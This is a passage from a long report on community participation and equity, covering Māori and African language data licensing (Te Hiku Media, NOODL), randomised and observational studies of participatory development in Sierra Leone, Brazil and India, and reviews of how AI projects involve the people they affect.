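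Control also has drawbacks, and Te Hiku acknowledges one in its own history. Communities that lock knowledge away to protect it may also keep it from their own people, which stops it from passing to the next generation. Because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North, an archive they could not reach would do little for the language. Te Hiku therefore put much of its material online for tribal members but withheld the data for training AI.

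### What the new licences require

Both the Māori and the African responses draw on data sovereignty, the idea that a people should decide how others collect, store and use data that comes from them. In New Zealand the idea rests partly on the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, which upholds Māori authority over their taonga, or treasures. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, regards data as a living taonga. Its charter calls for Māori data infrastructure and for Māori to help govern the places that store their data.

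Te Hiku turned the principle into a set of licences. The strictest conditions apply to its API, which lets other people's software send in speech and get text back. According to Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, users must sign a legally binding agreement and may not use the API for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build Māori language datasets. The last rule bars a company from using Te Hiku's tool to label thousands of hours of Māori speech and then training a competitor on the results.

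Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also protects users. Whoever sends in a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Te Hiku contrasts this with Google's terms, which let the company make derivative works from what people upload.

For African data, Omino and the legal scholar Chijioke Okorie designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, drew on case studies from Masakhane, among other evidence. NOODL has two tiers:

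- Users in developing countries, meaning any country the World Bank does not class as high-income, may use the data if they credit its source and share what they make from it on the same terms.
- Users elsewhere must also provide a benefit before they start. The dataset's provider decides what it should be. It could be money, but also computing power, training or a role in developing the product.

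The licence allows commercial use. A Kenyan start-up can sell what it builds, and so can an American company that has provided the benefit.

NOODL was first used for DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which Nekoto and colleagues call Luo. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University in Kenya led the work. People who had helped create the dataset attended workshops on how to share it, and they chose NOODL. Participants therefore had a say over what happened to their work after it was finished, unlike the people who labelled ImageNet or ranked ChatGPT's answers.

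Such workshops matter because researchers often choose a licence without much thought. Okorie found that many people in African language research used open licences they did not fully understand. Some had little choice, since funders often require grant holders to give up all rights over the data they create. Gordon and Madekufamba's *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* studied 249 African language projects and found that most lacked clear copyright and licensing information, so nobody can be sure what outsiders are allowed to do with them.

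### Disagreement about where to draw the line

NOODL's critics include people who want more openness and people who want tighter control. Some open data advocates objected that it would restrict access to a shared resource. Tarkowski disagrees, arguing that anyone can still use the data and that the extra conditions apply to people who have the means to meet them.

Staff at Lelapa AI, an African language technology company, wanted to favour Africa over the rest of the world, rather than favouring developing countries as a group, arguing that developing countries are not equally powerful either. Lelapa later wrote its own licence, Esethu, which favours Africa in this way.

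The company had a point, because NOODL's tiers depend on a country's income, not the user's size. A large Chinese AI company gets the same easy terms as a student in Kisumu, while a small university in Portugal has to negotiate. Tarkowski calls the omission of China a limit of the licence. Esethu's rule would put stricter terms on the Chinese company, but it would also treat a Bolivian language activist the same as Google.

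Other groups use older licences. Mozilla Data Collective's *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)* lists six datasets, including recordings of Nigerian languages such as Tyap and Gbagyi. Several carry a standard Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. This licence is easier to understand than NOODL, but it bars Nigerian start-ups from using the data commercially, just as it bars multinationals.

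### Can anyone enforce these rules?

| Rule | What gives it force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the recordings private | Physical control | Companies can find other recordings |
| Te Hiku's API agreement | A signed contract | Binds only those who sign |
| NOODL | A public licence | The provider has to notice a breach and act on it |
| Traditional Knowledge labels | Goodwill | No legal force |

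NOODL is hard to enforce because a dataset leaves few visible traces in a finished model. If a company in California trained on DhoNam without offering anything in return, the only sign might be that its product understood Dholuo well. Wanzare's team would have to suspect a breach, prove it and pay for a lawyer in another country. Tarkowski considers enforcement an open question and says the licence also needs a trusted institution to manage access and more examples of what counts as a fair benefit. The licence's creators hope that contact between users and communities will prevent some disputes.

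Te Hiku's contract is easier to enforce, because Te Hiku knows who has signed it and can presumably cut off their access. Enforcement still depends on Te Hiku finding out what users do with the text they receive.

Kukutai, a Māori scholar, reports that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. A Māori speaker may be able to object if someone misuses her personal information, but a tribe has no equivalent right over its members' speech. Birhane and colleagues write that existing data sovereignty laws often require communities to be key decision-makers, which is too optimistic for New Zealand. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples affirms their right to control their cultural heritage, yet Kukutai describes the lack of enforceable intellectual property rights as a serious barrier.

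Copyright also often belongs to someone outside the community. When a visiting scholar records a song, the rights may go to the scholar or to a museum. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes how this affected a plan for Traditional Knowledge licences that began in 2008. The communities' most urgent concern was material they could not license because they did not hold the copyright. The organisation now offers labels that state a community's wishes, but users are free to ignore them.

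### Refusing to share as a form of influence

Te Hiku's refusal took effect at once because it held the recordings and could keep them without anyone's agreement. Amsterdam, by contrast, could overrule its Participation Council. Te Hiku's refusal counts as participation by the test set out earlier, and it had more influence than most consultations.

The refusal gave Te Hiku the bargaining power to set terms for using the data, rather than having to give it away or lock it up. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a New Zealand government design team asked Te Hiku for permission to use its licence for cultural material but kept standard open licences for its general work. Te Hiku has accepted similar conditions itself. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, announced terms for Te Hiku's access to its recordings. Nobody could profit from the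 access or reuse the material in ways the parties had not agreed, and a review would check whether the tools had improved at handling dialects.

But refusal protects only the data a community holds. OpenAI has released Whisper, a speech recogniser that covers many languages, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the broadcaster's evaluation of it, whose title includes the phrase "another case study in Colonisation". A developer that can gather enough Māori speech elsewhere doesn't need Te Hiku's 300 hours, so Te Hiku can't prevent such a model from being built by withholding its recordings. The power to refuse is therefore greatest when few other recordings of the language exist, and it shrinks as speakers post more recordings online.

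Refusal also requires someone with the authority to refuse, and that person is hard to find when a language belongs to many groups. According to Te Hiku's history, members of its own tribes were cautious about the technology, partly because they worried that people from outside the region would control their knowledge. The history argues that keeping the data with their own people could ease those fears. The readers from other tribes might see this differently.

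*Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes a newer project with a different approach to ownership. Keegan, a university researcher, has decided not to release a synthetic Māori voice publicly. He is discussing its guardianship with the three tribes of Katipa, the speaker, because he thinks it belongs with them, not the university. None of the three is among the tribes that own Te Hiku. This arrangement would keep control close to the speaker's own community, but if every voice had its own guardians, a developer who wanted a tool for all Māori speakers might have to negotiate with dozens of guardians.

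Masakhane gave up this kind of power when it published its datasets, because thousands of people may already have copied them. Its members can still argue about what to do next, and Birhane and colleagues say that the project aimed to create forums in which people could veto or object. But a veto would apply only to future work and could not recall the copies.

### The two projects by 2026

Te Hiku's tools now in use include Kaituhi, which transcribes Māori recordings; Rongo, an app that helps people with pronunciation; and Whare Kōrero, which carries programmes from tribal radio stations around the country. Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy is measured by word, that means about eight mistakes per 100 words in Māori and 18 in mixed speech. This is good enough to search an archive, but a person still has a fair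 amount to correct.

Public money paid for much of this work. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, traces the funding for the speech research to a Māori claim to a share of the 4G radio spectrum under the Treaty of Waitangi. In 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku a further $13 million for Papa Reo, a multilingual platform (Scoop, *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). Papa Reo was the only Māori-led project, and the only one from outside a university, to receive money from that fund. A later grant from the business ministry, MBIE, supports tools for analysing climate research in Māori and English.

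This history limits how far other communities can copy Te Hiku, which had a 30-year archive, the trust of elders, treaty rights to bargain with and a wealthy state to pay for the work. It has kept control of its data while working with companies on its own terms. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* names the New Zealand firm Dragonfly Data Science as Te Hiku's partner on Kaituhi, and Te Hiku also uses tools from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

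Masakhane relied on a Google Cloud grant to pay for the computing behind its larger early models, and some of its contributors worked at Google and Amazon. The community has since moved beyond translation. Its MasakhaPOS dataset, published in 2023, helps software identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in 20 African languages.

Funding for African languages has grown. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) advertised grants of $250,000 from the LINGUA Africa programme for open data, models and applications. By August, the programme had chosen 26 projects covering more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, with over 500 million speakers in total (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). The projects address practical needs in health, farming and justice, so it may become easier to see whether speakers benefit.

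NOODL has spread slowly. In April 2026 Tarkowski described it as one licence applied to one dataset, but two more were already online:

- Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) contains over 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda. They are all in English so far, with Acholi, Lango and other local languages to follow.
- Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026) has recordings of one man reading in Bulu, a language of Cameroon. It adds rules of its own, limiting use to research and forbidding anyone to share the files again.

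The extra rules show that some providers want more control than NOODL gives them. They also make the terms harder to follow, because the standard licence lets users in Africa share and sell what they build.

Māori campaigners were still pressing for more protection in 2026. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts in June that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger safeguards. At a workshop in November, the technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori data should stay in Māori hands, since its value leaves the community when companies take it (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Dan Te Whenua Walker, another Māori technology leader, instead emphasises that Indigenous communities need to help shape AI and not merely consume it (Tukaki, 2026, *Who Owns the Future?*). The two aims are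 compatible, but a community with few engineers may have to choose which one they work on.

The people closest to the work have most clearly benefited. Masakhane's members gained mentors and skills, and more than ten had published their own research by 2020. Te Hiku gained funding, a searchable archive and tools that it controls. There is much less evidence about whether ordinary speakers benefit, because accuracy scores and download pages don't show how many people use a tool or what it does for them.

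Lelapa may be an early test of whether local ownership spreads the gains from language technology. Whitehead (2026), in *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa*, reports that the company has added synthetic speech to its products and is preparing to sell outside Africa. If it succeeds, more of the profit from African language technology will go to an African company. Whether any of it reaches the people who recorded their voices will depend on the terms they agreed to.

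## Village development and city budgets: does participation make results fairer?

If participation reliably made results fairer, confusing it with equity would do little harm. Governments and aid agencies have spent heavily on letting villagers and city residents decide how to use public money, so researchers in international development have studied for decades whether ordinary people benefit from community projects.

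### What almost 500 studies found

The World Bank put almost $85 billion into local participatory development over about ten years. Two of its economists, Mansuri and Rao, reviewed almost 500 studies of what such programmes achieve in *Localizing Development* (2013). Some programmes gave villages or neighbourhoods a role in managing aid money, while others moved money and authority to elected local governments. Mansuri and Rao call both kinds "induced" participation because governments or donors organised them, unlike "organic" participation, which citizens start themselves. Amsterdam's Participation Council and OpenAI's ranking exercise were induced, while Te Hiku Media's work is closer to organic.

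The people who took part tended to be richer, better educated, male, of higher social status and better connected politically than those who did not. This may be partly because giving up a day costs a poor person more. Poor people also often gained less than their better-off neighbours, because spending tended to follow the preferences of powerful residents. Development researchers call this elite capture. According to Mansuri and Rao, it or similar forms of exclusion were more likely when:

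- a few people held most of the wealth and power
- the community was poor or remote, had low literacy, or had wide gaps between castes, races or sexes
- a large sum of money arrived and attracted the attention of the better-off
- communities had to compete for funds by application, which could shut out the weakest
- residents had to pay part of the cost, which tended to exclude the poorest.

Organisers can avoid some of this exclusion because they choose whether to hold application contests and share costs. They have much less control over a village's literacy or caste divisions.

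Participation still modestly improved the quality of local infrastructure. In the few studies that compared them, community-managed building projects were better built than government-run ones. Setting up community health groups had virtually no effect on health by itself, but programmes that combined community involvement with trained staff or improved clinics reduced maternal and infant deaths by more than the staff or clinics did alone. Where elected local governments controlled spending, money shifted towards less advantaged residents, though this depended on electoral incentives and on oversight by higher levels of government.

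Communities were also more satisfied with decisions they had taken part in, even when their participation hadn't changed the outcome. That may be a good reason to involve people, but it means their satisfaction isn't evidence of fair results. What people say they want isn't always reliable either. A few studies found that the staff who ran meetings strongly influenced the preferences residents expressed, because residents often said what they thought the staff wanted to hear.

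A review this broad can only describe tendencies. Results varied widely from place to place, and in many of the health and education studies it was unclear whether participation had caused the improvement. Research in Sierra Leone, Brazil and India provides more detail.

### Sierra Leone: better latrines, but no more say for women

Three years after its civil war ended in 2002, Sierra Leone launched a programme called GoBifo, which means "move forward" in the Krio language. It used community-driven development, in which villagers choose and manage small projects with outside money. Each village got about $4,700, or roughly $100 per household, to spend on projects such as latrines, school repairs or carpentry training.

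Chiefs and older men had traditionally made the decisions, and GoBifo tried to give women and adults under 35 more say. One of the three signatories on the village bank account had to be a woman. Villages had to show that they were including both groups before receiving further payments. Staff spent about a day a week in each village and recorded how many women and young people spoke at meetings.

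Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, studied 236 villages. A computer randomly chose half of them to receive the programme, so the programme is the most likely explanation for any large differences that appeared later. The table shows some results from 2009.

| Measure | Villages without GoBifo | Effect of GoBifo |
|---|---|---|
| Had a working latrine | 46% | +21 percentage points |
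| Had a working post for a traditional midwife | 8% | +17 percentage points |
| Small traders in the village | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| Used vouchers for building materials | 54% | −2 percentage points (could be chance) |
| Women who spoke at a village meeting | 1.9 | −0.2 (could be chance) |

As the programme was ending, the researchers set two practical tests. In the first, every village received vouchers for building materials, which were valid only if residents raised twice as much money themselves. Villages that had spent almost four years running projects together were no more likely to raise the money than the others. In the second, villagers met to choose between batteries and salt as a gift while observers recorded who spoke. On average, 25 women attended each meeting and about two spoke. This may be an example of what Young called internal exclusion.

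Village leaders kept control of the new committees. In villages with and without the programme, about 88% of committee chairs were men and about half were chiefs or elders. More women became treasurers, holding 57% of those positions in GoBifo villages compared with 31% elsewhere, but this didn't measurably increase their say over other village decisions.

Despite this, Casey and colleagues found that villages shared the project's benefits fairly evenly. To test for elite capture, they gave each village a tarpaulin and came back unannounced five months later. Fewer than 3% of villages had used it to patch one person's roof, and most had used it for something communal, such as drying rice. However, villages without GoBifo were just as fair, so its participation rules cannot be the reason. The researchers handed over the tarpaulin at an open meeting, which may have made it harder for a chief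 to keep.

The trial can't show whether participation led to the better latrines, because GoBifo villages got both money and participation rules, and the other villages got neither. The programme spent roughly as much on training, organising and oversight as it did on grants. Casey and colleagues think the grants probably explain most of the improvement, but they cannot rule out that the emphasis on inclusion helped villages use the money well. A third group of villages that got grants without participation rules would have helped to settle this.

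The researchers also showed how easily an organisation could make a participatory project look like a success or a failure by choosing which measures to report. Before analysing the results, they published a plan that committed them to a set of hypotheses and measures. They then used a few of their 334 measures to support two false conclusions. One was that GoBifo had strengthened village institutions, because more villages took minutes at meetings and more women belonged to women's groups. The other was that it had weakened them, because fewer people voted in local elections.

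Changing who has power in a village may take longer than four years. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, returned to all 236 villages in 2016, eleven years after the launch. GoBifo villages still had more working public facilities, averaging 3.5 from a list of 12, compared with 2.5 in the other villages. Institutions such as community groups had improved slightly, by about 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much villages normally differ), compared with 0.20 for infrastructure and economic activity. The effect on the inclusion of women and young people was still too small to distinguish from zero.

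The early results on institutions are also disputed. As Casey and colleagues acknowledge, Anderson and Magruder (2022) reanalysed the data with a more sensitive statistical method and found some positive effects. But even on the most favourable reading, a great deal of effort produced only small changes. Before analysing the 2016 data, Casey and colleagues asked 126 experts to predict the results. Sierra Leonean policymakers were consistently more optimistic than academics, and their predictions proved too high, which is a reason not to rely on organisers' own impressions of how well participation works.

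### Brazil: city budgets and infant deaths

Participatory budgeting lets residents help decide how their city invests its money. The best-known version began in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, in 1989 and spread first through cities run by the left-wing Workers' Party. Details vary, but a typical yearly cycle works like this:

1. Residents attend open neighbourhood meetings, list the works they want and elect representatives.
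2. The representatives combine these lists into a set of priorities for the city.
3. The mayor's team and a council of elected residents turn the priorities into an investment plan. They give weight to how many people a project would help, how poor the area is and how badly it lacks the service.
4. The city's legislature votes on the budget, and the representatives check whether the city carries out the works.

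Because of the weights in the third step, a poor district without sewers can rank above a richer one that sent more people to the meetings, so fairness doesn't depend entirely on attendance.

*The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) covers 3,650 areas of Brazil between 1990 and 2004, of which 228 adopted participatory budgeting at some point. Participatory budgeting increased the share of the budget spent on health and sanitation by two to three percentage points, or 20–30% of the average share in 1990. Total spending per person did not rise, so the money came from other services, including education and administration. Infant deaths fell by one to two per 1,000 infants, or about 5–10% of the 1990 rate.

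These two results are consistent, because poor sanitation is a major cause of infant deaths and fewer than 20% of Brazilian households had a connection to public sewers in the early 1990s. Health and sanitation spending also seems to have had more effect in areas with participatory budgeting. Her estimates imply that moving a tenth of the budget into health and sanitation was associated with about 1.6 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 in those areas, compared with 0.4 fewer elsewhere. Residents may have directed the money to places that needed it more, or watched more closely how the city spent it.

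Participants in Porto Alegre had lower incomes than the average resident and were more likely to be women, according to a 2002 survey. This differs from the usual pattern, in which better-off people dominate. However, the residents they elected to the budget council were above the city average in education or income. Fewer than 1,000 people took part in the first two years, but once the city started building what they had asked for, turnout rose to 8,000 in 1992 and eventually to more than 20,000 a year, which was still only about 2% of the population.

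In Brazil, unlike in Sierra Leone, mayors chose which places would take part. The areas that adopted participatory budgeting were on average richer, more urban and better educated. To account for this, Gonçalves tracked how each area changed over time, adjusted for the mayor's party and trends in each state, and compared adopters with similar areas that had not adopted it. This makes her findings fairly convincing, but a capable mayor might both introduce participatory budgeting and run better clinics, and her method could not fully separate the effect of the budgeting from that of the mayor.

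Other researchers disagree about the effect on health. *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010), a study of Brazil's 220 largest cities, also found that participatory budgeting slightly increased the share of spending on health and education, but found little evidence that it made people better off. Later research was more positive. *Public engagement for public health* (2020) found a substantial fall in infant mortality, especially where the programme had become institutionalised. Researchers writing on the website Good Authority reported that infant mortality was almost 20% lower in places that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years.

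Time could explain part of the disagreement, since a sewer takes years to plan and build. But many mayors abandoned participatory budgeting, so the cities that kept it for eight years may have been the ones where it was already working, or ones that were better run in general.

Infant mortality is a much better measure of equity than attendance, but it is still an average. New sewers mainly help households without sewers, so the gains in Brazil probably went largely to poorer families. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare infant mortality in rich and poor districts of the same city, because a city's average can improve while the gap between its districts grows.

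### India: women in charge of village councils

In 1993, a constitutional amendment in India required states to give village councils more control over spending and to reserve a third of council headships for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people in several villages and looks after local wells, roads and public buildings.

In 1993 West Bengal reserved a third of ordinary council seats for women, who won 36% of seats at the next election. But only 196 of the 3,324 councils then chose a woman as head, the only position with real power. In 1998 the state began reserving headships for women too. Officials went down a numbered list of councils and reserved the headship of every third one, so the choice of councils was effectively random.

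Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, used this to study 265 councils in one district each in West Bengal and Rajasthan. They compared the requests and complaints that men and women had brought to the councils with what the councils built.

| | What women raised more often than men | What councils with reserved headships did |
|---|---|---|
| West Bengal | Drinking water and roads | Invested more in both |
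| Rajasthan | Drinking water, but not roads | Invested more in water and less in roads |

The most persuasive result is that spending on roads under female heads moved in different directions in the two states, following what local women had asked for. If female heads simply preferred certain projects, or were less able to get roads built, it should have moved in the same direction in both. J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, reports that female heads invested in 2.62 more drinking water facilities on average and that roads deteriorated by 8%, which matches the pattern in Rajasthan. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found no evidence that the women's inexperience, poorer backgrounds or lower chances of re-election explained the difference.

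All the councils had to reserve a third of their ordinary seats for women, so comparing those with and without a reserved headship shows what women gained from holding the top job, beyond what they gained from having seats. The head cannot veto the council's decisions, but she is its only full-time member. In an earlier version of the study, Chattopadhyay and Duflo also found that women were more likely to take part in policymaking if a woman led their council, so giving women power increased participation. GoBifo had tried to work in the other direction, by getting women to participate so that they would gain power.

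The study measured what councils built, not whether women's lives improved. Men in Rajasthan who wanted better roads lost out. A reserved headship also doesn't necessarily help the poorest women, since the women able to run for office generally came from lower-middle-class families. Still, spending shifted towards people who had previously had little say, which makes this the clearest of the three cases in which a change in power led to a fairer use of public money.

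The change was also fragile at first. Women rarely won headships that were open to men, and no woman who had held a reserved headship in these districts won re-election. Mansuri and Rao cite other research in which women became more likely to stand for unreserved seats after serving in reserved ones. They conclude that quotas have to last long enough to change attitudes.

### What the more successful programmes had in common

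| | Sierra Leone | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people gained | A grant to manage and places on a village committee | A say in the city's investment plan | Headship of the council, for women |
| Who could still overrule them | Chiefs and elders | The mayor and the legislature | A majority of the council |
| Results | Better infrastructure, with no clear gain in women's say | More spending on sanitation and, in most studies, fewer infant deaths | Spending closer to women's requests |
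| Strength of the evidence | Random selection, but money and participation came together | No random selection | Random selection |

The programmes in Brazil and India worked through governments that already had budgets, staff and legal duties. GoBifo set up new committees alongside the chiefs and left the chiefs' power intact. Casey and colleagues suggest that this is why it changed so little, and contrast it with Indian quotas, which gave women authority over sizeable resources within a formal part of the state. Mansuri and Rao similarly argue that participation works best when a responsive state supports it. Local people can hold officials to account only if courts, auditors and the press work properly.

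Residents can influence city spending even when the budget isn't legally binding. Brazilian law let mayors ignore the projects listed in a budget, even when residents had chosen them. But residents knew what the city had promised and how much it should cost, and their representatives could check whether the work had started. This gave mayors a political reason to follow through. Residents didn't have much to decide where a mayor had little money left after paying debts and salaries.

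Neither Brazil nor India relied on participation alone to produce fair results. Brazil also had a rule that favoured poorer districts, and India reserved power for a group that the usual process left out. However, the countries compared are very different, and nobody has tested which feature mattered most.

### What carries over to AI projects

Well-funded programmes that worked for years to include disadvantaged people often failed to give them more say or a larger share of the benefits, so a few workshops on an algorithm are unlikely to do so reliably. Equal participation may itself be part of justice, but a developer who wants to claim that a system is equitable still has to measure who benefits from it and who is harmed by its errors.

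The same pattern in who takes part probably applies to AI projects. An open invitation in a village attracts people with time, education and connections, and nothing obvious would stop an open invitation to discuss software from doing the same. In Pittsburgh's food project, for example, most participants were graduates. But Porto Alegre shows that poorer people will take part when they can see that it gets things built.

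The Indian results suggest reserving authority as well as seats. In the housing example, the department could reserve one place on a panel of twelve for a tenant from the damp blocks, or it could let those tenants choose the chair of the committee that decides what counts as urgent. The Indian evidence favours the second option, but only by analogy. A council head is an elected official with a salaried staff and a public budget, and few AI projects have anything similar.

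The size of the effects does not carry over. Nobody can use the Brazilian results to predict how much participation would reduce an algorithm's errors. There are also several reasons why participation might achieve less in AI:

- Villagers can see whether they have a new latrine, but a benefit claimant cannot see that a model wrongly flags people like her more often than others.
- Brazilian and Indian voters can remove a mayor or a councillor. Users of a chatbot have no vote on who runs the company.
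- A village or city has boundaries, so it is fairly clear whom a decision affects. A language model may affect people in a hundred countries.

Fairness can be much easier to measure in AI systems than in village development. Casey and colleagues had to send survey teams to 236 villages, while a housing department could compare waiting times between blocks from its own records in an afternoon. For some unfairness in software, good measurement therefore matters more than participation, although people still have to decide which differences are unfair.

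Three of the AI projects described earlier measured how fair their results were: Pittsburgh's food algorithm, Anthropic's model trained on the public's rules and Amsterdam's Smart Check. None of the results shows what participation itself contributed.

A better test would assign groups at random, as the Sierra Leone study did, and add the third group that study lacked. Researchers could randomly divide 90 willing housing offices into three groups of 30. The first would keep its existing system, the second would get software designed by experts, and the third would get software whose priorities tenants had set. Both software groups would have the same budget and the same engineers. A year later, comparing the gap in repair times between the worst and best blocks across the groups would show whether the tenants' involvement had made the service fairer. The researchers would need to commit to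 that measure before they saw the results.

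## How to measure each aim, and what reviews of AI projects found

Few AI projects will be part of a randomised trial, so anyone judging one usually has to work from its records. Teams tend to record whatever is easiest to count, such as workshop attendance, but participation, inclusion, influence and equity each need different evidence.

| Aim | What to look at | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
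| Participation | How many people took part, in what, and how often | The number of invitations |
| Inclusion | How participants compare with the people affected, what help they got, and whether others responded to what they said | A high attendance |
| Influence | Which decisions changed because of participants, including whether to build or use the system | The number of suggestions |
| Equity | Benefits, burdens and errors for each group | An average result, or satisfied participants |

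Reviewers of AI projects have mostly studied influence and, more recently, recruitment. They have reported more on how teams involve people than on whether the finished systems treat people fairly.

### Four questions and four levels

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues compared nine traditions of involving people, including participatory design, deliberation and social choice theory, which combines people's preferences mathematically. They arrived at four questions to ask about any project:

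- Why does it need participation? A team may expect a better product, or may think that people have a right to shape what affects them.
- What is on the table? It could be the screen layout, the model or the whole project.
- Who takes part, and who chose them?
- What form does participation take? A survey and a two-year partnership are both possible answers.

The answer to each question falls on a scale with four levels. The housing department's repair software shows the difference between them:

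| Level | What participants do | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Tenants put five types of repair in order of urgency |
| Include | Discuss options that someone else drew up | Tenants debate three ready-made ranking rules |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Tenants and engineers write the rules together, and the department picks one |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Tenants run the review and decide whether to have the software |

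Arnstein's ladder places a project on a single rung, but here a project can reach a different level on each question. The department might choose its participants together with a tenants' association, then let them comment only on the complaint form. It would score well on who takes part but badly on what is open to discussion.

### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues applied these questions to 80 research papers whose authors had used participatory methods to design an AI system.

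| What the project did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Tried to match the system to people's preferences or values | 52 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let participants affect the model, for example its objective or error thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members from beginning to end | 3 |
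| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

Most of these projects were consultations. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80, and no team involved participants early on in discussing how participation should work. Participants' comments on the interface are useful, but commenting on it doesn't give them a say in whose repair comes first.

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers built their sample. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a team that residents had talked out of using AI would probably not have written one. The finding therefore shows that AI projects that went ahead did not offer participants this choice, but not that communities never stop AI projects.

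Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who had written these papers, who said they had wanted to give participants more power. Researchers in companies had to fit participation around targets set by senior management, and those in universities needed quick publications and often had only short-term funding. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours, but argued that two hours was better than nothing. Another regretted starting with the people easiest to contact, because that left out the people the system was supposed to benefit.

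The 12 had all published participatory work and agreed to talk about it, so they were probably more committed to participation than most AI developers. If even they had to scale back their plans, a lack of goodwill was probably not the main obstacle.

### When someone else stands in

Some teams save time by asking one person to speak for another. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, educators played children to help design a robot, and actors played patients to help design a health counselling bot. One interviewee recruited colleagues at a technology company who shared the intended users' background, but acknowledged that people who work at such companies may be unusual in other ways.

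A stand-in can contribute useful knowledge. A teacher, for example, knows how a classroom works but may not know how it feels for a ten-year-old to be corrected by a robot in front of friends. When a teacher stands in for children, an evaluator should therefore record that a teacher took part and that no children did.

User research specialists can also separate participants from engineers. They help people understand the technology, but they decide which comments to pass on. One technical interviewee rarely got to speak to the participants.

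Other projects train a model on a person's choices and let it vote for them, as the Pittsburgh food charity's algorithm did. The person takes part at first, but the model keeps voting the same way even if they later change their mind. One interviewee compared modelling people's values to hitting a moving target. A fair record would therefore include the date each person last checked their model.

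Language models make it possible to leave people out altogether, by simulating their answers from a description of them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested this on four public datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's difference from that average. The models' average answers broadly followed people's, but the models explained only about 2% to 11% of the individual differences. In all four datasets, the other participants' average answer to the same question predicted a person's answer better than the language model did.

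Suppose patients give a chatbot an average of 7 out of 10, but a woman with poor eyesight gives it 2. A simulation that predicts 7 for every patient, including her, may look accurate overall because it is close for most of them, but it misses the complaint the hospital most needed to hear.

In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable, so these differences were not just random. Giving the model a fuller description of each person improved its predictions only a little. Ahn and colleagues included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in their tests, and newer models may do better. But even a perfect prediction would not be participation, because the person wouldn't know about it and couldn't refuse.

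Simulated people may be more useful for practice. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers tried out their interview questions on simulated participants. This helped them notice their own assumptions and reconsider whom to interview, though they worried that fluent answers could hide weak questions. A team that practises this way has prepared for participation but has not yet involved any real people.

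### Has the pattern changed?

Mushkani's 2026 catalogue of 131 projects records participation in problem formulation in 85, and describes 39 as community-led and only six as public consultations. These figures may overstate any improvement on the 80 earlier projects, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented route to influence, and many of the earlier ones would not have qualified. He also warns that his figures describe his collection and not the whole field.

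The two collections have more similar results for the model itself. Mushkani recorded participation in model training in 16 projects (12%) and in model development in nine (7%). *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* found that 10% of projects let people affect the model. People seldom have a say in the most technical stages, even in a collection chosen for influence.

Mushkani built his catalogue partly from 95 projects that Magana Arango and Shilton had already reviewed in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, so the two reviews are not independent. Magana Arango and Shilton found a wide range of methods, with workshops and interviews the most common. Only 57 of the 95 projects described their methods in enough detail for the reviewers to match them to stages of development. Some evidence had also disappeared, such as Colombia's AI policy website, which went offline after a change of government.

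Missing records also make it hard to judge inclusion. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 projects found their participants. Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects, and participants did in five. Only 17 projects explained how they had recruited every group, so readers can't fully tell who had a chance to take part in the other 20.

Kim and colleagues also applied the scale from consult to own. They coded ten projects as giving ownership to at least one group, a much higher share than the 2023 findings would suggest. But they deliberately looked for varied projects, and several of the ten are older than the 2023 review, including Masakhane's translation work from 2020. The ten projects show what is possible, but they don't show that ownership has become more common.

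The five researchers interviewed all relied heavily on people they already knew. One tried calling strangers because staying "too close to home" meant hearing from people with the same interests, but such calls often went unanswered. To judge inclusion, an evaluator should therefore ask how a team found its participants as well as who they were.

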